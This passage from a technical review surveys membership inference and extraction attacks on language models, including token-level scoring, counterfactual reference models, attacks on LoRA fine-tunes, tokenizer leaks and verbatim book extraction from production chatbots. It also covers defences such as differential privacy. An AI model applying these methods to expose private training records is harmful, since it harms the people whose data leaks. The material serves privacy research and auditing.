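A single score for a whole text can hide which part of it the model memorised. Tao and Shokri address this with an attack called InfoRMIA, which can score each token separately. If p is the target model's probability for a token and r is the reference model's, the score for the actual token x is:

score = log(p(x) / r(x)) + Σ r(z) × log(r(z) / p(z))

The sum runs over every token z in the vocabulary and measures how much the two models' predictions differ. This attack needs more output than LiRA does because it also uses the probabilities of tokens that do not appear in the text.

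Suppose a letter of 200 tokens contains a three-token surname, each token of which scores 4, and every other token scores zero. The average is only 0.06, so the letter looks harmless even though the model has memorised the name. A text can also score high without containing private information. When Tao and Shokri fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts containing synthetic personal information, two of the ten highest-scoring texts had no private tokens. Private tokens scored slightly lower on average than other tokens. In news articles, however, people's names and the titles of artworks had the highest average scores. The AUC for whole texts is therefore a poor guide to whether a model reveals the sensitive parts.

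Token scores did not make pretrained models much easier to attack. On the Pile, InfoRMIA's average AUC was between 0.52 and 0.54, about the same as for the plain loss attack. Tao and Shokri had no suitable reference model, so they used a small Pythia model after a single training step. That model gives nearly equal probabilities to all tokens, so it probably provides little information about which texts are easy to predict.

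### What carries over to frontier models

The largest model that Hayes and colleagues attacked has 1 billion parameters, and frontier models are many times larger. The AUCs in their table cannot be extrapolated to that scale, because increasing model size and increasing training data have opposite effects on AUC, and the table shows no consistent trend. Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what weaker attacks could achieve, but 0.7 is not a proven maximum for all attacks. LiRA reduces each text to one average loss, and a different attack might extract more information. Only a guarantee such as differential privacy would rule that out.

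Repetition should also make data easier to detect in frontier models, because this effect follows from how training works. A web page that a frontier model processes once among trillions of tokens is probably hard to detect, but a page that appears many times, or a high-quality source the developer deliberately repeats, is at greater risk. Outsiders cannot afford to train 128 copies of a frontier model, though published checkpoints such as those of OLMo 2 can partly replace these copies.

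Results for pretraining are weak evidence about later stages, when developers fine-tune models on much smaller datasets. With only one reference model, InfoRMIA had an AUC of 0.84 against a GPT-2 model fine-tuned for one epoch on news articles, and found 23% of members at an FPR of 1%. After four epochs, the AUC was 0.945. A frontier model could therefore reveal almost nothing about a typical web page in its pretraining data and still expose customer conversations or medical notes used for fine-tuning.

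## How published checkpoints, recipes and datasets help an attacker

Few outsiders can train reference models for a large language model, but a published checkpoint or training recipe can partly make up for this. Even the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, reveals something about the training data. If a developer publishes the data, anyone can look up a record in it.

### A training run with known additions

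Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues measured the value of different references in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open one-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI trained on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a shorter stage called mid-training. The institute published the checkpoint between the two stages, the mid-training data and the random seed that fixes the order of the data, so the researchers could repeat mid-training with the same data in the same order, replacing only about 0.14% of the tokens with documents they chose. The institute's own model served as the counterfactual, a nearly identical model trained without those documents.

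The documents came in 7,814 pairs, mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The two documents in a pair had the same source and similar lengths, and the earlier checkpoint found them about equally hard to predict. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data, so a consistent difference between members and their partners must come from training, not from their dates or subjects. The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which both documents were new to the model and the member appeared once.

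For each document, the researchers calculated:

gain = average log-probability per token in the new model − the same average in the counterfactual

Members gained 0.022 more than their partners on average, and the member had the larger gain in 85% of pairs. A rise of 0.022 makes each token about 2% more probable, which compounds over 1,000 tokens to make the whole document about four billion times more probable.

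ArXiv papers that neither model had trained on also gained 0.042 on average, and training on a particular paper added only another 0.023. About 90% of the inserted text came from arXiv, so the new model had probably improved at predicting arXiv papers in general. Without the partners for comparison, the researchers would have mistaken that improvement for evidence of membership.

### The value of each reference

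An attacker with a reference model can score a document by taking its average log-probability under the target model and subtracting its average under the reference. The next table shows how well this worked with three references, and how well seven simple scores worked without a reference. The last column covers a different task, detecting that the model trained on a whole collection.

| What the attacker has | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Pairs needed to detect a collection |
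|---|---|---|---|
| The target model only | 0.52 to 0.57 | 1.2% to 1.6% | not reported |
| The checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| A model retrained with the published recipe | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The exact counterfactual | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

The checkpoint is a weak reference because it never went through mid-training, so the difference between it and the target reflects 50 billion tokens of other text as well as the document in question. The retrained model went through the same stage, which removes most of the difference caused by the other text. No real attacker would have the exact counterfactual, but the retrained model came close to it.

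However, 0.745 is an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve with a recipe. The "retrained" model was another of the institute's own runs, which used the same data files in a different order. An attacker with only a written description of the data would have to reconstruct the mixture, and errors in the reconstruction would weaken the reference. The order of the data mattered little, since two of the institute's runs differed by only 0.0001 per token on average on text that neither had trained on. This suggests that the exact data mixture is the part of a recipe most useful to an attacker, and that the random seed adds very little.

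### One document or a collection

Even with the exact counterfactual, the attack found only 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1%. If one in ten of the documents tested were a member, about 30% of the flagged documents would be members. Banaei and colleagues then divided each document's score by an estimate of its random error, based on how much the differences varied from token to token. The attack then found 8.8% of members at the same FPR, and 49% of the flagged documents would be members if one in ten of those tested were. With the retrained model as the reference, this score found 8.1% of members.

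The difficulty is that the effect of training varies greatly between documents. The average advantage of a member over its partner was 0.022, but its standard deviation was 0.031. Averaging over many pairs reduces this variation. Suppose a test may wrongly report training 5% of the time and must detect real training 80% of the time. The number of pairs it needs is roughly:

pairs = (2.49 × standard deviation / average advantage)²

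With these figures, the formula gives just over 12, so the test needs 13 pairs. The result applies to the whole collection and does not show which documents the attack would detect. Even the earlier checkpoint, which is almost useless for a single document, is good enough when the attacker has 87 pairs.

These small numbers depend on having non-members that closely resemble the members. When the researchers compared StackExchange posts with 13 arXiv papers that the model had never trained on, the test wrongly identified the papers as members more than 99.9% of the time. A larger collection would not have helped, because all the papers shared the same general improvement. An archive owner running such a test therefore needs similar documents that were definitely not in the training data, and these may be hard to find once the archive is online.

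### Which documents are easiest to detect

Repetition made individual documents much easier to detect. For arXiv papers, the average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to the maximum of 32.

| Copies in the training data | TPR at 1% FPR | Precision if 1 in 10 is a member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 2 | 14% | 61% |
| 4 | 41% | 82% |
| 8 | 79% | 90% |

The estimates for repeated papers are rough because each uses only about 100 pairs, so one or two non-members determined the threshold, but the trend is still clear. A developer who publishes how often each source was repeated during training also shows attackers which sources to target.

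The attack also worked better on some types of document than on others. Training raised the log-probability of StackExchange posts and arXiv papers by similar amounts, but the attack's AUC was 0.962 on the posts and 0.718 on the papers. The posts are short and often formulaic, and their scores varied less for reasons unrelated to membership. With a threshold set for StackExchange, the attack found 52% of the posts used in training at an FPR of 1%.

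Setting a separate threshold for each source raised the overall TPR from 3.8% to 16.5%, or to 31.4% with the better score. A single threshold was too strict for most documents because arXiv non-members scored high. To use this method, an attacker needs suitable non-members from each source. A developer's list of sources would help the attacker decide which kinds of documents to collect.

Longer documents were easier to detect, but the gain levelled off. For arXiv papers, the AUC rose from 0.587 when the first 16 tokens were scored to 0.726 when the first 4,096 were. Scoring the rest of each paper added 0.003. A long book may therefore provide far less evidence than its length suggests.

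In these experiments, when a document was inserted during training made little difference to its effect on the final model. Documents inserted early had a large effect at first because the learning rate was still high, but later training removed most of it. Those inserted in the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 updates had a peak effect of 0.084 and kept at most 21% of it, while those inserted after update 20,000 had a peak of 0.022 and kept 82%. Both groups therefore finished at about 0.018.

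An attacker may be able to detect a document seen early in training more easily from intermediate checkpoints than from the finished model. The institute published a checkpoint for every 1,000 updates, and an attacker could look for a sudden rise in the document's log-probability between two of them. Banaei and colleagues do not report testing this attack.

Turning the model into a chat assistant did not remove the membership signal. The researchers applied the institute's full post-training recipe to both the target and reference models: fine-tuning on example answers, training on people's preferences and reinforcement learning. About 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, while the TPR at 1% FPR rose slightly, from 3.8% to 4.7%. StackExchange posts lost much more of their signal, with an AUC of 0.745 after post-training. An outside attacker would probably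 do worse, because the researchers gave their reference model exactly the same post-training as the target.

All these results come from one small model and one stage of training. The inserted documents also started at the beginning of the model's input window, which may have made them easier to detect than documents packed together in the usual way.

### Fine-tuned models and their public base

When a company fine-tunes a public model on private records, an attacker can often use the original model as a reference, because it has usually never trained on those records. The attacker only has to download it and compare the probabilities that the two models assign to a record. A much higher probability after fine-tuning is evidence of membership, although training on similar records can also raise it.

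A company that publishes a model fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can hardly conceal the base model. This popular method leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights that work only with that base. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether the base model helps attackers. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on sets of 8,000 to 10,000 records, for three epochs each. The table shows the AUC of Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K% that adjusts each token's log-probability for how predictable the position is.

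| Fine-tuning data | AUC without the base model | AUC with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| Conversations with chatbots | 0.687 | 0.721 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.689 | 0.775 |

On the news data, the base model was generally a better reference than a model the researchers had fine-tuned on other news. But in the OLMo 2 experiment, the earlier checkpoint was a much worse reference than a retrained model. That retrained model used the exact data mixture, which an attacker targeting private data would not have. A short round of fine-tuning also changes a model much less than 50 billion tokens of mid-training, so the base model stays closer to the fine-tuned model than the earlier checkpoint does to the mid-trained one.

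A newer attack uses the base model more effectively. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, examine only error positions, where the correct token is not the fine-tuned model's first choice. Their reasoning starts from how training works. When a model gives the correct token a probability p, one training step pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. The push is 0.1 if p is 0.9, but 0.95 if p is 0.05. Training therefore leaves its strongest traces on tokens that the model predicts badly. The attack compares log-probabilities in the fine-tuned model with those in the base model and calculates:

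score = total rise at error positions / total fall at error positions

If the rises add up to 30 and the falls to 10, the score is 3. The attack runs each model once per record and needs no training. The next table gives its TPR at an FPR of 1% on XSum, a collection of news articles, after three epochs of fine-tuning.

| Model | All weights fine-tuned | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
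| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA reduced the leakage at every size, but by less for the larger models, and it is not a dependable defence. When Ilić and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2 on a different set of news articles, the attack found 46.7% of members at the same FPR. Subtracting the base model's average log-probability, the simplest way to use a reference, found only 3.8%. A company that tested its model with the simpler method would have badly underestimated the risk.

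Concealing the base model would not stop every attack. The attack in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) needs only the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities. The attacker puts related text in the prompt before the record and measures how much this raises the record's probability. The related text acts somewhat like another step of training, so it raises the probability of a member less than that of a non-member, because the model has already learned most of what it can from the member. The attack had an AUC of 0.942 on HealthcareMagic, a medical dataset, and found 51.8% of members at an FPR of 1% on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Withholding log-probabilities would block these attacks in their present form, but a company cannot withhold them once it has published the weights.

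Training for fewer epochs also reduces the risk. Ran and colleagues found that the AUC of the best attacks could approach 1 after ten epochs, by which time the models had begun to get worse on new data. Only two of the four defences they tried reduced the risk while keeping the model useful: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and leaving certain layers out of the fine-tuning. A dropout rate of 95% lowered the best AUC by up to 0.154.

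### What a tokenizer reveals

Developers often publish a model's tokenizer even when they keep the model secret, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate the cost. Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in the training text and merges them into a new token. It then repeats this, often more than 100,000 times. The ordered list of merges therefore shows which pair was most common at each step.

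Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use the list to work out what kinds of text the tokenizer trained on. Suppose the text is a mixture of English and computer code, and the tokenizer merged pair A when it could have merged pair B. In samples of the same size, pair A appears 10 times in code and once in English, while pair B appears twice in code and 7 times in English. If c is the share of code in the mixture, A can be more common than B only if:

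10c + 1(1 − c) ≥ 2c + 7(1 − c)

So c must be at least 43%. Every other merge adds limits, and together they leave only a small range of possible mixtures. The attacker has only samples of each kind of text, so the limits may contradict each other slightly. The method therefore looks for the mixture that violates them least.

In tests on mixtures of five languages, the typical error in each language's estimated share was about 0.02 percentage points. For five kinds of English text, such as books and academic papers, it was about 1.3 points. Hayase and colleagues then estimated that GPT-4o's tokenizer trained on 39% non-English text, and that code made up about 60% of the data for the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and Claude. A tokenizer's training data may differ from the model's, so these figures are only a guide to what the models trained on.

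Proportions like these don't identify any record, but an attacker can use them to learn which kinds of text are common enough to be worth testing, much as they could use a published summary of the data. A developer who publishes the tokenizer but withholds the mixture may reveal more than intended.

A tokenizer can also reveal whether a particular website was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du et al., 2025) gives the example of "davidjl", a token in OpenAI's tokenizers that comes from a Reddit user's data. A rare string like this becomes a token only if some part of the training text repeats it often. The attacker trains 96 tokenizers on random collections of websites, some with the target website and some without, and finds the tokens that appear only when the website is included. The more of these tokens the published tokenizer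 contains, the more likely the website was in its training data.

The researchers tested this on 4,133 websites with about 1.7 million pages, using half of the sites to train each target tokenizer. Against a tokenizer with 200,000 tokens, the attack had an AUC of 0.771 and found 35% of member websites at an FPR of 1%. For websites with 800 to 1,200 pages, the AUC was 0.882 and the TPR was 62.5%. Larger vocabularies leaked more, presumably because they have room for rarer strings. All 96 tokenizers took just over two hours to train, so people who could not train a reference language model can still run this attack.

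But the tokenizers in these tests were trained on far less text than the corpora behind commercial models. A site with 1,000 pages supplied roughly one in every 800 training pages. In a corpus of billions of pages, most sites would have a much smaller share, so few of their unusual strings would become tokens. The attack therefore probably threatens mainly very large sites and sites that repeat unusual strings.

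A developer could remove rare tokens before publishing. When Tong and colleagues removed every token that occurred fewer than 64 times in the training data, the AUC fell from 0.771 to 0.717, and the tokenizer became only slightly less efficient. The developer could also publish the vocabulary without the order of the merges. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a tokenizer can work without the merge list, which contains strictly more information than the vocabulary. Withholding the list would block the current method of calculating data mixtures, but it would not stop the attack on websites, because that attack checks only which tokens are in the vocabulary.

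### Looking up records in published data

When a developer publishes the full training data, the attacker's remaining obstacle is the size of the data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool of the same name that covers all 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens used to train a larger OLMo 2 model. Its index sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. A search can therefore discard half of the remaining positions at each step, and needs only about 40 steps to find a passage.

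OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of the model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the most distinctive ones and shows up to ten documents for each, with the most relevant first. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. Anyone who has a record can also search for its text directly in the underlying index.

This kind of search can expose more than membership, because someone who searches for a name can also read the text around it. Liu and colleagues warn that their tool could make personal information in the training data easier to find. They also point out that any provider with access to its model's training data could offer the same service. Doing so would disclose parts of the data even if the provider never released the full dataset.

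OLMoTrace finds only exact matches, so a record may be in the data even if a search finds nothing. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, leaving short fragments that many other files also contained, so the true source often no longer ranked first. Even when a search does find a match, the model's answer may not have come from that document.

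Open datasets can contain sensitive records that their creators never examined. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 images showed people's résumés. The creators had used software to detect faces so that the download program could blur them, but the software missed an estimated 100 million faces or more. The dataset also lists the position of every face the software detected, which would help anyone who wanted to extract the faces. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded CommonPool and related datasets more than 2.2 million times.

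CommonPool's creators published links to the images, not the images themselves. If a website deletes a photograph, new users can't download it from that link, but earlier users may still have copies. People can request removal of their data through a search tool, but they first have to suspect that it is there. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same kind. One of LAION-5B's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. Strangers can also use search tools for such datasets to find other people's records.

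A model may train on only part of a public dataset, so finding a record there does not always show that the model trained on it. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen all trained on subsets of LAION-5B. If a developer names the dataset but keeps its selection rules secret, and trains on a random tenth of the records, finding a record in the dataset raises its probability of membership to 10% before the attacker queries the model. The attacker can then use membership inference to try to raise that probability further.

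## Tests on deployed models whose training data are secret

Most companies keep the training data of their leading models secret, so an outsider who runs a membership attack on such a model can't check the results against a list of members. In place of such a list, researchers sorted texts by date. Their attacks seemed to work well, but other researchers later matched the results without querying a model.

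### Benchmarks split by date

A model cannot have trained on a text written after its developer stopped collecting data, so researchers use newer texts as non-members. They treat older texts as likely members if they come from sources that most developers use. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events since 2023. Researchers then measure how well an attack's scores separate the old texts from the new ones.

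But old and new texts differ in more than membership. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built classifiers that examine only the text, without querying a model. One rule for WikiMIA flags a text as a member if it mentions no date after 2022. At an FPR of 5%, this rule found 52% of members, while the best published attack found 43%. A classifier based on word counts found 95%. The table gives their best results for this benchmark and four others.

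| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Classifier without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg (old books) | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, one month either side of the cut-off | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

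Some of these benchmarks' creators had tried to make members and non-members alike. The Gutenberg benchmark contains only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg put the non-members online later, after changing the format of its prefaces. The LAION-MI team had used software to translate the non-members' captions into English, so a stray Russian letter usually indicated a member.

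Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*. Their word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA and 0.94 on BookMIA. When they cut the first and last tenth of each Gutenberg book to remove the effect of a format change, the AUC was still 0.89, partly because books put online later contained fewer old spellings and racial slurs. They found at least ten new attacks whose developers had relied on such benchmarks.

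On random splits of the Pile, where members and non-members differ only by chance, the word-count classifier did little or no better than guessing. But on the GitHub code in Duan and colleagues' filtered benchmark, it had an AUC of 0.68, as high as the attack result Tao and Shokri reported for the same code. The filter may therefore explain most of the apparent leakage from GitHub code.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, replaced WikiMIA's older pages with Wikipedia pages that the Pile's creators had held out of the training data. Neither these pages nor WikiMIA's newer ones were members, but Min-K% still separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.7 because it was detecting the difference in dates.

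An attack's score on a date-split benchmark is informative only if it clearly beats the score of a good classifier with no access to the model. Researchers still use date-split data, and Baidoo and Diboo list this practice as a recurring pattern in the work they reviewed.

### Why a high score is not proof

Better benchmarks would not be enough for someone who wants to prove that a commercial model trained on a particular text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no membership inference attack on ordinary text can provide this proof, because nobody can establish its false-positive rate. The relevant rate is:

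FPR = probability that the attack flags this text when the developer trains the model without it

Measuring how often a membership test would wrongly flag a particular text would require training many models without that text. Outsiders do not know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and retraining a large model even once would cost too much. They can only test the existing model on other texts, which does not measure the same thing.

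Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an extreme case. Suppose that models trained without a certain article have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 the other half, depending on chance events in training. On every other unseen article, the loss is always 1. An attack that flags an article as training data when its loss is below 0.5 never flags the other unseen articles, so its false positive rate appears to be zero, even though it is 50% for this article. Chance can also affect attacks on real models. Hayes and colleagues found that changing only the order of the training data reversed many of an attack's decisions.

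Testers can reduce the difference in dates by choosing non-members from just after the cut-off date, but the test then covers only texts from just before that date. If the developer copied the website a year earlier, none of those texts are members. Stated cut-off dates can also be wrong, because developers sometimes add newer data.

In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagine an auditor telling a judge or jury that a membership inference attack shows a company used a sensitive record. The company replies by showing that the attack also flags similar records it never used. Rezaei and Liu found that attacks often make this mistake. They concluded that attacks can identify a group of similar records the model has memorised, but cannot reliably identify which of them it was trained on.

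This argument is about proof, so an attack may still provide some evidence. But without a known FPR, nobody can calculate how much a positive result should raise the odds that a record was in the training data. Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference for testing privacy defences, where researchers control the training and can measure the FPR directly.

### Random strings and watermarks

A data owner can avoid the problem by planting something random before publishing. Suppose a newspaper picks one of 1,000 meaningless strings at random and hides it in the code of a web page. Later, it calculates a model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model did not train on the string, the newspaper's choice had no effect on the model, so the chosen string has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. If the test reports training whenever the string is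 among the k lowest of N candidates, then:

FPR ≤ k / N

The limit holds for any model, however erratic, because the randomness comes from the newspaper's choice, not the training. The string must be meaningless so that it does not influence what other people write.

Planting hidden strings cannot help with text that is already online. A developer may also strip the strings out, and a string that appears only once may leave too faint a trace to detect.

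A watermark spreads the random choice over a whole text. The publisher uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favours words from one. A model trained on enough of this text will favour the same words. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected such training when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. But few publishers own close to 5% of a pretraining corpus, so this result is more relevant to fine-tuning.

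### Dataset inference

Maini and colleagues proposed testing a whole collection of texts at once, so that many weak signals add up. Their method, dataset inference, requires a trusted third party with access to the model's loss. An author who suspects that a developer used their published work supplies it together with comparable writing that nobody else has seen, such as unpublished drafts. The third party then follows four steps:

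1. Divide the published texts and the unpublished texts into two halves each.
2. Calculate 52 different membership scores for every text in the first halves.
3. Train a simple linear model on those scores to distinguish published texts from unpublished ones. This finds out which scores are useful for this kind of writing.
4. Apply the linear model to the second halves and use a t-test to check whether the published texts look more like members on average than the unpublished ones do.

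Testing on the second halves guards against overfitting because the linear model has never processed those texts. Maini and colleagues tried the method on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and 20 parts of the Pile, with 1,000 texts per group, and detected training on all 20. The p-value, the chance of so large a difference if Pythia had not trained on the texts, was below 0.001 for 19 parts and 0.01 for the other. When Pythia had trained on neither group, every p-value was at least 0.58. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts.

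The main difficulty is finding suitable unpublished texts. The Pile's creators set theirs aside at random, but an author's drafts are not a random sample of the author's work. A published article is usually more polished and complete than its drafts, so a model might predict it more accurately even without having trained on it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing the published version of a text with an alternative can mislead even if the author chose between them at random. In their example, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites, but not on the books, would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", so the test would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the novel. A fair comparison would require replacing the name everywhere on the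 web and retraining the model.

This objection is strongest for famous works and much weaker for a report that nobody quotes, but the report's author would still need matching unpublished texts. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this match, and that a developer could refuse access without a suitable legal framework. Banaei and colleagues avoided the matching problem by using paired documents and choosing at random which one in each pair to train on.

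### Text recovered from production models

Extraction, in which a model reproduces its training text, gives Zhang and colleagues a third acceptable kind of proof. They give a rough limit for how often it could mislead:

FPR ≲ number of prompts tried / number of equally plausible outputs

If a model is given the first sentence of a news article and reproduces the next several sentences exactly, the match is very unlikely to be chance, because the article could have continued in countless ways. We learn nothing about a model's training data when it continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", since that continuation is obvious.

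Nasr and colleagues recovered training text from ChatGPT in 2023, including one passage of just over 4,000 characters. They did not know the training data, so they confirmed membership by comparing the output with a large collection of text that the developer had probably used. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, *Extracting books from production language models*, 2026).

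Ahmed and colleagues themselves recovered much longer passages in August and September 2025. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The table is not a ranking because the settings differed between models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its figure partly reflects its safeguards. Most experiments on other books recovered 10% or less.

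To support their claim that the books were in the training data, Ahmed and colleagues counted only near-verbatim passages with at least 100 matching words. They took the books from Books3, a collection that had circulated online since 2020. As a control, they tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' cut-off dates, and recovered nothing. They also recovered nothing from *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that is in Books3, so a failed attempt is not evidence that a book was absent from the training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) makes the same point about extraction in general.

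A short exact match is weaker evidence of membership than a long one. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them exactly. It reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of members and about 1.8% of non-members, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and at most 0.04%. The non-members were newer articles, and the difference in dates may have made the 10-token test look more reliable than it is.

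Even a long match shows only that the passage was in the training data, perhaps as a quotation on another website. Extraction also works best on text that appears many times, so someone whose medical notes appeared only once in the training data would probably have no such evidence.

### What text-only access hides

Ahmed and colleagues had to work from generated text because production services typically withhold log-probabilities. Cooper and colleagues' results for an open model show how much memorisation this can hide. They calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce each passage of *The Da Vinci Code*, and counted a passage as memorised if that probability exceeded the highest for any passage in a newer book by the same author. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but someone who could only sample text would recover 12.3% of it verbatim, even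 with 100,000 attempts per passage. One passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95% confidence.

When a developer withholds log-probabilities, outsiders without special access also cannot use dataset inference or rank planted strings. Other restrictions make the remaining evidence harder to interpret. Google's service sometimes stopped returning text, which Google attributed to its protections against reciting copyrighted material. Chat models also tend to answer a prompt instead of continuing it, which defeats the standard extraction test. Hallinan and colleagues found GPT-4o harder to test than OpenAI's older models and took this as a sign of better privacy protection, but a change in how the model responds could produce the same result.

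Outsiders also cannot count on repeating an experiment. Ahmed and colleagues limited theirs to about a month because production systems change. By the end of November 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's own interface.

### Evidence in court

Ahmed and colleagues describe three court decisions that address what a model has memorised or can reproduce. In the American cases *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, both decided in 2025, the judges found that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits. Both noted that the plaintiffs had not brought compelling evidence that the models could output legally recognisable copies of their books. By contrast, a German court found, in a case that the music-rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, that both the text a model outputs and the text it has memorised can be infringing copies. That ruling was under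 appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published their paper in January 2026.

Reproduced text is also stronger evidence of training than a summary. Zhang and colleagues describe a lawsuit in which authors pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books. This is weak evidence that it trained on the books themselves, because a model could learn to summarise them from Wikipedia and reviews. The New York Times had stronger evidence for its lawsuit against OpenAI, because ChatGPT had reproduced passages from its articles.

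Cooper and colleagues report that litigants now often cite research on memorisation but do not always consider whether their own evidence came from a valid test. A party relying on a match of only ten tokens, for instance, would need to show how often the model produces matches of that length for comparable text it never trained on.

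## Language models trained with differential privacy, and audits of the guarantee

Outsiders can seldom prove what data a secret model was trained on, but a developer can limit in advance how well any membership attack can work by training with differential privacy. The usual method is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks.

### How private training works

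In ordinary training, the developer takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. The developer then adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with another batch. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and leave a clear trace in the model.

DP-SGD limits the size of that trace and hides it with noise. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, describe each step of the algorithm as follows:

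1. Choose a random batch, including each example independently with a small probability.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length c, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If c is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.5 stays the same.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, then add Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × c, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
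5. Use the noisy sum to update the parameters.

Clipping ensures that adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most c, so the developer knows how much noise will hide it. The random batches add protection because an attacker does not know which steps used the example. Software called a privacy accountant combines the privacy losses from all the steps into one epsilon and delta. The guarantee covers the model's parameters after every step, so the developer can publish checkpoints without weakening it.

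### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) describes it as the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. No larger one appears to have followed. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) still used it as the main example in June 2026, and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) used it that November. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), Google has used differential privacy to fine-tune models with several billion parameters for internal use, but this does not protect the pretraining data.

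The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) gives an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. An epsilon of 2 limits any attack on a single sequence to a TPR of about 7.4% at an FPR of 1%.

The delta is less strict than it looks, because the dataset's 13 trillion tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences, each of which is a record. Delta is therefore slightly more than one divided by the number of records, and ideally it would be far smaller. This is less of a problem than it would be for some other procedures, because DP-SGD cannot expose records outright.

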